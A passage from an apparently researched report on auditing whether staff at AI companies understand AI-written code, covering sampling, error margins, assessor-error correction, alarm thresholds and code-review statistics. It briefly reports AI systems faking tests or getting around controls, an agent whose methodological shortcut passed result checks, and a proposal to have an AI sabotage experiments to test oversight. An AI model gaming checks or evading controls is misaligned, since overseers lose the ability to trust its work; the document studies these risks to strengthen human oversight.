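Under the PCAOB standard, financial auditors likewise project the errors in each group separately and then add the projections. The unweighted rate also depends on how the company divided its sample. If it had drawn 45 high-consequence changes and 15 routine ones, the same two failure rates would have produced an unweighted rate of 25% instead of 20%, while the weighted rate would still be 12%.

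The weighted rate doesn't reflect how much harm each change could do. A misunderstood change to the company's training code counts the same as one to an internal web page, so managers should look at the 30% before the 12%. However, part of the gap between the groups may come from the pass mark if the company requires better answers about failure modes for high-consequence changes. The company could check this by also grading those 30 changes by the routine standard.

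### The margin of error

The standard error of the weighted rate combines the uncertainty in both groups:

√(0.1² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 30 + 0.9² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 30) = 0.05

The standard error is 5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a rough 95% interval of 2% to 22%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the routine group, because its result counts for nine-tenths of the total.

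This simple method works badly when a group contains few failures. For the routine changes alone, it gives an interval from −1% to 21%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. If no routine change had failed, it would give a margin of zero, even though 30 passes cannot prove that staff understood all 3,600 changes.

Exact intervals and Wilson intervals avoid these problems. An exact interval contains every true failure rate that would not make the observed number of failures surprisingly high or low. With 3 failures in 30, the upper limit is 27%, because at that rate the chance of seeing 3 or fewer would be only 2.5%. A Wilson interval is a close approximation that needs only a short formula and is usually slightly narrower.

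| Group | Failure rate | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-consequence | 30% | 14% to 46% | 17% to 48% | 15% to 49% |
| Routine | 10% | −1% to 21% | 3% to 26% | 2% to 27% |

The company can also combine the two Wilson intervals into one interval for the weighted rate. For the upper limit, it takes the distance from each group's rate to that group's upper limit, multiplies it by the group's share of changes, squares the two results, adds them and takes the square root. It then adds this to the weighted rate of 12%. For the lower limit, it does the same with the distances to the groups' lower limits, but subtracts the result from 12%. The interval becomes 6% to 26%, so the rough version understated the worst plausible failure rate.

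### Missed sessions

The company's failure rate is 12% if the three missed sessions count as passes, although nobody showed that they understood those changes. If those sessions count as failures, the routine rate doubles to 20% and the company's rate rises to 21%, with an interval of 11% to 37%. Each missed routine session adds 3 percentage points because it represents 120 changes, while a missed high-consequence session would add a third of a point.

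Financial auditors ordinarily count items they cannot test as deviations, but the PCAOB standard has a more detailed rule for errors in account balances. If counting the untested items as wrong would not change the auditor's conclusion, the auditor can leave those items alone. Otherwise, the auditor should look for other evidence and consider whether the reason the items are missing casts doubt on the honesty of managers or staff. If the fictional company had promised to investigate at a failure rate of 15%, its decision would depend on the three missed sessions, so it could not ignore them.

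Holding the sessions late doesn't fully solve the problem, because the teams have had extra time to study. A late pass is a good reason to let a team release its work, but it is weak evidence that the team understood the change when it approved it. The company should keep the session in its statistics as missed and report the late result separately.

### Correcting for assessors' mistakes

Assessors miss some gaps in understanding and fail some people who understand their work. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct surveys for errors in medical tests, adjusts the failure rate for both kinds of error. Calibration sessions with people whose understanding the company already knew might show, for example, that assessors fail 80% of those who don't understand their work (the sensitivity) and pass 95% of those who do (the specificity).

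Reported failures then have two sources. Assessors correctly fail 80% of the changes that staff do not understand, and wrongly fail 5% of those that they do. If staff understood everything, the reported rate would be 5%. If they understood nothing, it would be 80%. Each additional point in the true rate therefore adds 0.75 points to the reported rate. To work backwards, the company subtracts the 5 points that false failures alone would produce and divides the rest by 0.75:

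(12% − 5%) / 0.75 = 9.3%

In general, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula gives no answer if assessors are equally likely to fail people who understand a change and people who don't. The denominator is then zero, and the verdicts contain no information about understanding.

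The correction lowers the estimate but widens its interval, because dividing by 0.75 magnifies sampling error. The limits of 6% and 26% become about 1% and 28%. This interval is still too narrow, because it treats the sensitivity and specificity as exact. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, make this criticism of how researchers often use the formula in COVID-19 surveys, and add that the formula often produces negative estimates.

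Suppose the company measured its assessors' accuracy in 40 sessions with people who understood the change and 40 with people who didn't. The true specificity could then be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. At 99%, the corrected failure rate would be 14%. At any specificity below 88%, it would be negative, meaning that false failures alone could account for more than the reported 12%. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less, since a range of 65% to 90% would put the corrected rate between 12% and 8%. When most staff understand their changes, a company should therefore hold more of its calibration sessions with people who understand the change.

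Rogan and Gladen also proposed an interval that allows for uncertainty about the assessors, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it is known to perform poorly because it relies on a bell curve. A safer method is a simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks plausible values for the two groups' reported rates, the sensitivity and the specificity, calculates the corrected rate each time, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results.

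Assessors may also judge some kinds of change more accurately than others. *From Alarms to Probabilities* applies the formula to people who reviewed possible faults in industrial machines. In a blind test on the hardest cases, the reviewers wrongly reported a fault 57.9% of the time. The correction therefore uses a false-alarm rate of 5% to 10% for groups of mostly clear cases and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones. An AI company should likewise measure accuracy separately for routine and high-consequence changes. If specificity were 98% for routine changes and 95% for high-consequence ones, the corrected rate for the whole company would be about 13% instead of 9%.

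The correction should cover only sessions that took place, since no assessor could have made a mistake in a missed session. Correcting the 57 completed sessions and then adding the 3 missed ones as failures gives a failure rate of 19%. Applying the formula to the whole 21% would wrongly leave the rate at 21%.

Because the assessors' accuracy is so uncertain, the company should publish the uncorrected 12% as its main result and the corrected 9% beside it. The uncorrected rate is also good enough for comparing quarters, as long as the assessors' accuracy and the mix of changes stay the same.

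### What the report should contain

Bodkin and colleagues want periodic reports to give the number of audits, failures, conditional passes and minor gaps, and the time teams took to fix problems, broken down by unit and technical area. The reports would also say how often assessors decided against holding a meeting, and how long teams took to attend one. This would help managers run the programme, but an outsider also needs to know how precise the failure rate is and which work it covers. The fictional developer could publish this summary:

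| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Frame | 4,000 AI-made changes merged as pull requests during the quarter. Unlogged experiments and decisions are not included. |
| Draw | 30 of 400 high-consequence and 30 of 3,600 routine changes, picked at random each week. Outside assessors can repeat the draw. |
| Missed sessions | 3, all routine. Two teams gave no good reason. |
| Rubric | Version 2, with a stricter pass mark for high-consequence changes. Conditional passes count as passes. |
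| Agreement | Before discussion, the two assessors agreed on 52 of 57 changes: 43 passes and 9 failures (kappa 0.73). |
| Results by group | High-consequence: 30% (17% to 48%). Routine: 10% (3% to 26%). |
| Overall failure rate | 12% (6% to 26%), or 21% (11% to 37%) if missed sessions count as failures. |
| Corrected rate | 9%, assuming 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The interval, from a simulation, appears in the full report. |

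The rubric version matters because a company could halve its failure rate by lowering the pass mark. If it changes the rubric, it should rescore some of the previous quarter's recordings with the new version to find out how much of any change in the rate comes from the rubric.

Results for changes that assessors picked on suspicion belong in a separate table. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) likewise warns that inspections of accounting firms, which mix random and risk-based selection, do not represent a firm's work as a whole.

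### Consequences in the published proposal

Bodkin and colleagues attach consequences to every result short of a pass:

| Result | Restriction | What has to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional pass | No automatic pause | The responsible manager fixes the gap by a deadline, and auditors check it |
| Failure | Work on the change stops, and nothing that depends on it may be released, even for internal use | A senior executive is responsible for fixing the gap by a deadline, and auditors check it |
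| Unable to assess, because the meeting did not take place in time | An administrative hold, with the same limits as a failure | The team attends a meeting |
| Repeated failures, or a failure that affects a critical system | The unit loses its authority to release anything | The company withdraws affected releases and adds safeguards |
| Failures throughout the company | Those above | The company revises its safety framework and the processes that caused the failures |

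The administrative hold stops a team from avoiding a failure by never being available. Auditors monitor whether the restrictions are enforced, but the engineering and research leaders who enforce them are also the people under the most pressure to release products.

Bodkin and colleagues leave the details of escalation to each company's safety framework, including how many failures count as repeated. Suppose a company suspends any unit with two or more failures in a quarter. It has ten units, each with 6 changes audited per quarter, and staff in every unit would fail on 10% of their changes. Each unit then has an 11% chance of two or more failures, so there is a 70% chance that at least one of the ten will be suspended. The company would suspend a unit in most quarters, even though all ten understood their work equally well.

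A rule that counts failures also penalises units that auditors visit more often. A unit with 20 audits and 2 failures has done better than one with 4 audits and 1 failure. Escalation should therefore depend on the failure rate and on whether the failures share a cause.

### How often a rule raises a false alarm

A company could also take a certain number of failures as a sign that understanding is poor throughout the organisation. For the 22 audits in the proposed pilot, this table gives the chance that each rule raises an alarm, assuming that assessors make no mistakes:

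| Alarm if at least | True failure rate 5% | True failure rate 10% | True failure rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 change fails | 68% | 90% | over 99% |
| 2 changes fail | 30% | 66% | 99% |
| 3 changes fail | 9% | 38% | 94% |
| 4 changes fail | 2% | 17% | 84% |

If a failure rate of 5% is acceptable and 25% is not, a rule that raises an alarm after one failure is nearly useless, because it does so in two-thirds of quarters at a company with no serious problem. Requiring three failures prevents most of these false alarms and still detects a rate of 25% nearly every time. But no rule in the table reliably distinguishes a rate of 5% from one of 10%.

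False alarms also add up over a year. At a true failure rate of 5%, raising an alarm at two failures would produce at least one false alarm in 76% of years, and raising it at three would do so in 33%. Assessors' mistakes add more. If staff understood every change but assessors wrongly failed 5% of the audits, 22 audits would still produce at least one failure 68% of the time.

Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who wrongly trusts a company's procedures may overlook a serious error, which makes the audit less effective. Wrongly distrusting them makes the audit less efficient, because the auditor does extra work that would ordinarily lead to the right conclusion. By this reasoning, a company can accept frequent false alarms if they only lead to more checking, but not if each one immediately stops all releases.

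The company could therefore respond to three failures by auditing another 22 randomly drawn changes, and take stronger measures only if at least three of those fail too. Both samples would have at least three failures less than 1% of the time if the true failure rate were 5%, and 88% of the time if it were 25%. The company must judge the new sample on its own instead of adding it to the old one. The second audit would take about 1,000 hours of assessors' time and delay any stronger measures by perhaps three months, during which the individual failures would stay restricted.

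### Acting on one change or on the whole rate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responds to both individual failures and the overall failure rate. Under its inspection procedure *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), licensed reactor operators take an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. Inspectors check that any operator or crew who fails gets further training and passes a new test. If more than 20% of individuals or crews fail, inspectors record a performance deficiency for the plant. If 50% or more fail, the regulator may also examine the plant's whole training programme.

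The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019) sets another threshold at 40%. A failure rate above that leads to a "White" finding, which is more serious than the "Green" finding for lower rates and leads to an additional inspection. The NRC based the thresholds on expert judgement, according to its *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025). The 20% threshold is meant to exclude isolated problems, and the 40% threshold is simply double that. The NRC says experience has shown that the thresholds work appropriately.

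An AI company could adopt this structure but has no good reason to use the same percentages. A nuclear plant tests all its operators, so its failure rate has no sampling error. If an AI company audited 30 changes, the failure rate in its sample would exceed the same 20% threshold 3% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%, 39% of the time if it were 20%, and 84% of the time if it were 30%. The rates also measure different things, because a reactor operator who fails lacks skills that the job requires every day, while an engineer who fails may misunderstand only one change.

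Acting on a single change makes sense only if the verdict on it is correct, however assessors chose the change. With the sensitivity and specificity assumed above, about one of the 9 high-consequence failures and one or two of the 3 routine failures would be false, meaning that staff did understand the change. The share of false failures is higher among routine changes because staff understand more of them.

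The company should check each failure against the code and the recording before it imposes a long delay. If an engineer predicted that the safety check would fail a model that it passes, the company can confirm the error by running the code. If the assessors only found an explanation vague, another assessor should review it. For a high-consequence change, the company should pause the release during this review, because a few days' delay usually does less harm than releasing an unsafe model. For a routine change, it could let work continue during the review unless the change affects something important.

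To act on its failure rate, an organisation needs a random draw, weighted results, a stable rubric and an interval. It also has to decide which end of the interval to use. When the insurer Fallon Health Weinberg estimates from a sample how much a healthcare provider has been overpaid, it demands repayment of only the lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval, which gives the provider the benefit of the doubt. The PCAOB instead gives the benefit of the doubt to the people who rely on the accounts. In its example with a 5% limit, an auditor who finds two deviations in 60 items (3.3%) may conclude that the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is too great.

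A company should use the lower limit when deciding whether to suspend a whole unit, because the penalty is severe and should not result from an unlucky sample. It should use the upper limit when deciding whether to relax other safeguards, such as compulsory human review, because it would then be relying on its staff's understanding.

The fictional developer's failure rate for high-consequence changes has a lower limit of about 20%, calculated by the insurer's method. That is enough evidence to investigate how teams approve changes to training code, release tests and controls on agents. The overall failure rate of 12% justifies much less, because its interval runs from 6% to 26% and could mean either a minor problem or a serious one.

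The investigation should start with the causes of the 9 high-consequence failures. If 6 came from teams that had relied on the same inaccurate AI-written summary, the company should correct the summary and have those teams study the code. If all 9 teams had lacked time to read what their agents wrote, correcting documents would not help, and the company would have to merge fewer changes or assign more people to understand them.

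## Judging what the result can and cannot show

The fictional developer's failure rate of 12% estimates only the share of the 4,000 listed changes that staff would have failed on if the same assessors had questioned them about every one that quarter, using the same rubric. Staff failed on 30% of high-consequence changes and 10% of routine ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of about zero to 39 percentage points. Staff probably do worse on high-consequence changes, at least by the stricter standard the company applies to them, but the gap could be small.

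The individual reports show which gaps in understanding are common. If staff in 8 of the 12 failed audits were wrong about what the code does when something breaks, the company has a good reason to start its training there. With so few failures, though, the true share of such cases could be from 39% to 86%. Managers and regulators will be tempted to conclude much more than this from the result.

### Whether the changes are correct or safe

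An audit measures whether engineers can explain a change, not whether the change works. An engineer who explains how slow replies could let an unsafe model pass the safety check would earn the top score, but the check would be just as dangerous until somebody rewrote it. Many changes work correctly even though nobody can explain them, so a failure rate of 12% doesn't mean that 12% of changes contain errors. A company still needs tests, code review and safety evaluations.

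Checking results is not enough either, because a faulty method can produce an acceptable result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at near-average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached a result that was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With different flies, the same method could have given a false result.

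### What staff understood when they approved a change

Assessors question staff some weeks after approval, and people learn and forget in the meantime. Suppose staff did not understand 20% of changes when they approved them. By the time of the audit, they have learned enough to pass on a quarter of those, but have forgotten 5% of the changes they did understand. The failure rate is then 15% + 4%, or 19%. This is close to the original 20%, but about one failure in five is a change that staff understood at approval and later forgot, and the audit misses a quarter of the changes they did not understand at approval.

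Records from before the approval help with individual cases, but to make a claim about the overall failure rate, a company would have to test people when they approve changes. It could pick some pull requests at random and ask each approver two or three prediction questions just before the merge. Approvers would soon expect this, so the results would not show how carefully they had worked before the testing began.

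### How changes work together

An audit that draws changes one at a time does not test whether anyone understands how they affect each other, and 4,000 changes form about 8 million pairs. Suppose one team perfectly explains a safety check that counts harmful answers, and another explains equally well why it cut the time limit for replies from 60 seconds to 20. Both teams pass, although nobody has noticed that the shorter limit removes most harmful answers before the check counts them.

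A researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory told Passi and Singh about a similar risk. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts to the wrong video frame, but the code still runs without errors and the charts look plausible.

Sampling larger units of work helps, because assessors can ask about everything that serves one purpose. To test the connections between projects, a company could also draw a few release decisions at random and ask staff to trace the evidence for each one, from the model's replies to the final approval. It should report these results separately, because neither team may be responsible for a gap between two projects.

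### Rare but dangerous gaps

Suppose staff misunderstand 4 of the 4,000 changes in a way that could lead to a disaster. A simple random draw of 60 has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. If all four are high-consequence changes, drawing 30 from that group of 400 raises the chance to about 27%. For a 95% chance with a simple draw, the company would have to audit about 2,100 changes. The assessors would still have to ask the right questions to detect the misunderstanding.

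A quarter without failures is therefore very weak evidence that no such gap exists. This is another reason to examine all of the most dangerous code instead of a sample.

### Comparing companies and years

A company with a failure rate of 10% may understand its work no better than one with 20%. It may instead divide its work into smaller changes, set a lower pass mark or have more lenient assessors. For a fair comparison, both companies would have to list changes by the same rule, and the same assessors would have to question staff at both. Chan and colleagues expect a similar problem with defect counts, because companies may define a defect or a review differently.

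A company's failure rate can fall while the number of changes its staff cannot explain rises. If the rate falls from 20% to 15% while the number of changes per quarter rises from 4,000 to 12,000, the number that staff cannot explain rises from 800 to 1,800. The company should report both the rate and the number.

### Staff who know about the audits

The fictional developer can generalise from its 60 randomly selected changes to the other 3,940, because staff approved all 4,000 without knowing which ones the assessors would pick. But the rate may not describe teams outside the programme, or the company before audits began. Staff who expect questions may read changes more carefully, or may do more of their work where nobody logs it.

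Bodkin and colleagues base their hope for more careful reading on the 1996 experiment about accountability, but a study by some of the same researchers is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which automated systems could mislead them. Making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

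*Check the box!* reports an experiment in which people chose job applicants with help from AI. Participants who were told they were responsible for the decision spent an average of 207 seconds on one level of the applicants' data, compared with 234 seconds in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that attempts to stop people from relying too much on automation have had little success, and that some people make errors even after opening information that shows the automation is wrong. By contrast, a thesis by Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment in which accountability improved performance, but notes that little research exists on accountability and automation.

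An audit might work better than these interventions because someone asks questions and a failure can block a release. A company could test this by introducing audits to its units in random order and comparing the first results from late starters with results from units that had already had audits for six months. With 30 audits in each group, the company could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a drop in the failure rate from 40% to 10%.

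### Whether scores predict defects or recovery

Audits would be much more valuable if poor scores predicted defects, slow recovery from failures or errors that reviewers overlook, but nobody appears to have tested whether they do. The closest evidence uses related measures. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues of three software projects, in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. But people can take part in a review without understanding the code. In the planted-error experiment, participants who rated their own understanding higher found errors somewhat faster, but those ratings may differ from an assessor's scores.

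Testing directly whether audit results predict defects would take a long time. Suppose 10% of the changes that pass an audit later cause a defect, and 20% of those that fail do. If a fifth of changes fail, a company would need about 700 audits for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which would take about three years at 60 audits a quarter. Requiring changes to pass the audit before release would also bias the test, because staff would study and repair the ones that failed. Complicated changes are probably harder to explain and more likely to contain defects, so the company would have to compare changes of similar size and difficulty.

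The company could get an answer sooner by planting faults. A few weeks after each audit, it could put a fault into a copy of the system and measure how long the team takes to find and fix it. With 60 teams, it would have a good chance of detecting even a moderate correlation (about 0.35) between audit scores and repair times. However, the test would cover only the kinds of fault the organisers had thought of.

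### What code review figures show

Companies already store code review figures, which take almost no work to collect and cover every pull request. Bodkin and colleagues analysed such figures for 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they found no trace of coding agents, with the nine months to June 2026.

They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. For reviewed pull requests, they also counted the comments that people attached to particular lines. These are the results without the bulk accounts:

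| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by a person | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Bodkin and colleagues emphasise the second row, where comments per line fell by more than half. The last two rows, which follow from their published totals, show that comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and that most of the drop in comments per line comes from pull requests getting longer. That is still a bad sign, because longer pull requests need more attention. However, the line counts include automatically generated files and copies of outside software, which reviewers may reasonably skip.

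The role of AI is also unclear. Over the study period, people typically reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than others, by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears when repositories are weighted by regular contributors instead of pull requests. Comments per line fell almost as much in pull requests with no trace of AI, perhaps because many of them contained undetected AI-written code. New repositories joining the data do not explain the fall, because 332 repositories that were active throughout showed a similar one. It is unknown whether the same has happened inside AI companies, whose code is mostly private.

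Even perfect figures on code review would not measure understanding, because a reviewer can study a change closely and have nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues accept that stable figures do not prove good understanding, nor falling ones poor understanding. In their case about crashed runs, most of the figures looked healthy, but comments per line had fallen while the team's output tripled, which gave the auditors a warning. Because the case is fictional, it cannot show how often the figures would give such a warning.

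### Surveys, defect counts and planted sabotage

Surveys are also cheap, but people's accounts of their work can differ from what they do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. About 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-made pull requests than human-made ones. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-made pull request, and 19% said they would block a human-made one. But in the public repositories, reviewers commented no more on pull requests with traces of AI than on others. The two studies cover different people, but a company that relied on a survey could easily think its reviews are better than they are.

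The survey lends some support to the way audits question staff. For AI-made pull requests, 55% of respondents considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 29% for human-made ones. Respondents also relied less on test coverage when the changes were AI-made. An assessor who asks what happens when only 40 replies arrive is checking whether somebody has done that reasoning.

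Chan and colleagues propose regularly surveying staff about how they use AI and how much time it saves. They consider these surveys easy to run, but warn that staff may stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over and they no longer see it as part of their job. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), also recommends collecting researchers' impressions, while noting that these sometimes mislead. If a survey shows that staff feel they are losing track of their systems, that is a good reason to start auditing.

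Defect retrospectives measure consequences instead of engineers' knowledge. A company would randomly select AI-made work and record who reviewed each item, what defects it had, how serious they were and when somebody found them. This would show whether weaker review goes with more defects. But Chan and colleagues expect it to take more effort than their other measures of oversight, and the company can count only the defects it finds. A retrospective would have missed the rule about small batches until a server fault exposed it, whereas an assessor could have found it within weeks of the merge.

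Chan and colleagues also propose telling an AI system to sabotage experiments or hide weaknesses in code inside a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, then measuring how often the company's oversight catches it. This tests the protection that matters most if an AI system works against its developers. It does not show whether AI systems would attempt sabotage without being told to, and a sealed-off copy may be unrealistic. Bodkin and colleagues add that the proposal focuses on automated monitoring rather than people. If a company catches most sabotage but its staff do badly in audits, it probably depends heavily on its monitoring software and should find out what happens when that software fails.

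### Whether people need to understand the code

These audits assume that people should understand AI-made code, which not everyone accepts. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI tools as a mundane step, comparable to higher-level programming languages or spreadsheets. Senior researchers also routinely take responsibility for work whose details they leave to others. If AI reviewed code better than people do, the time engineers spend preparing for audits might be more useful for deciding what to build and testing whether it works.

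Working practice is already moving in this direction. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a description of how organisations adopt AI in stages. He placed Anthropic at a stage where people step in only for exceptions, and said it was moving towards one where hundreds or thousands of agents run and Claude starts most of them. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither stage includes a check on whether people understand the results.

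They reply that AI review can help people but should not replace their understanding until strong evidence shows that this is safe. They cite research in which AI systems faked tests or got around controls, and note that even supporters of fully automated AI research describe its safety as an open problem. Passi and Singh likewise distinguish agents from older tools because people let agents decide how to do a task. Compilers also have bugs, which Chan and colleagues call rare but sometimes subtle. But a popular compiler has many users who can find them, while an agent may write a particular change only once, for one company.

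Better agents might not solve the problem. According to Passi and Singh, people can become complacent with highly reliable agents and fail to notice when something goes wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about how detailed the understanding has to be. In the fruit-fly case, somebody had to know the method, but not every line of code that implemented it. The numbering error between Python and MATLAB is harder to catch without knowing the code, because the results look normal. Assessors should therefore examine individual lines where a small error could do serious harm. The deep understanding of code that Bodkin and colleagues require seems right for a safety check but excessive for an internal web page.

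An experiment could test whether audits need to ask about code. One group of engineers would study a description of a system's design and behaviour, another would spend the same time studying its code, and both would then look for planted faults. If the groups found equally many, assessors could stop asking about code. A company could also let staff answer the hardest audit questions a second time with AI. The difference between the two failure rates would show how much staff depend on AI.

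### What the proposed pilot would measure

Bodkin and colleagues would pre-register the outcomes of their pilot, which means committing to them before collecting any data:

| Outcome | Success criterion |
|---|---|
| Conditional grades and minor gaps per audit, in each of the five areas | None |
| Agreement between auditors who grade separately | At least 90%, both on grades and on whether there are minor gaps |
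| Preparation finished within the time allowed | At least 90% of audits |
| Meetings held within the agreed period | At least 90% |
| Whether review figures and other warning signs predict gaps in understanding | None |
| Participants' opinions of the audit, the time it took and any effect on how they work | None |

These outcomes would show whether audits are practical and whether auditors apply the rubric in the same way, but not whether the grades predict defects or recovery from failures. The pilot could also provide little evidence about warning signs, because with 22 audits it would have a good chance of detecting only strong correlations (about 0.57 or higher).

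Bodkin and colleagues admit that a pilot with few findings would be ambiguous, because the staff might understand their work well or the audit might be bad at revealing gaps. If staff do not understand 10% of changes, even auditors who catch 80% of gaps would have a 16% chance of finding no failures in 22 audits, and auditors who catch only 20% would have a 64% chance.

Calibration sessions before the pilot would make such a result easier to interpret. If they showed that auditors catch about 80% of gaps, 22 passes would suggest that staff fail to understand at most about 16% of changes. Without the sessions, the 22 passes could come from auditors who miss nearly every gap.
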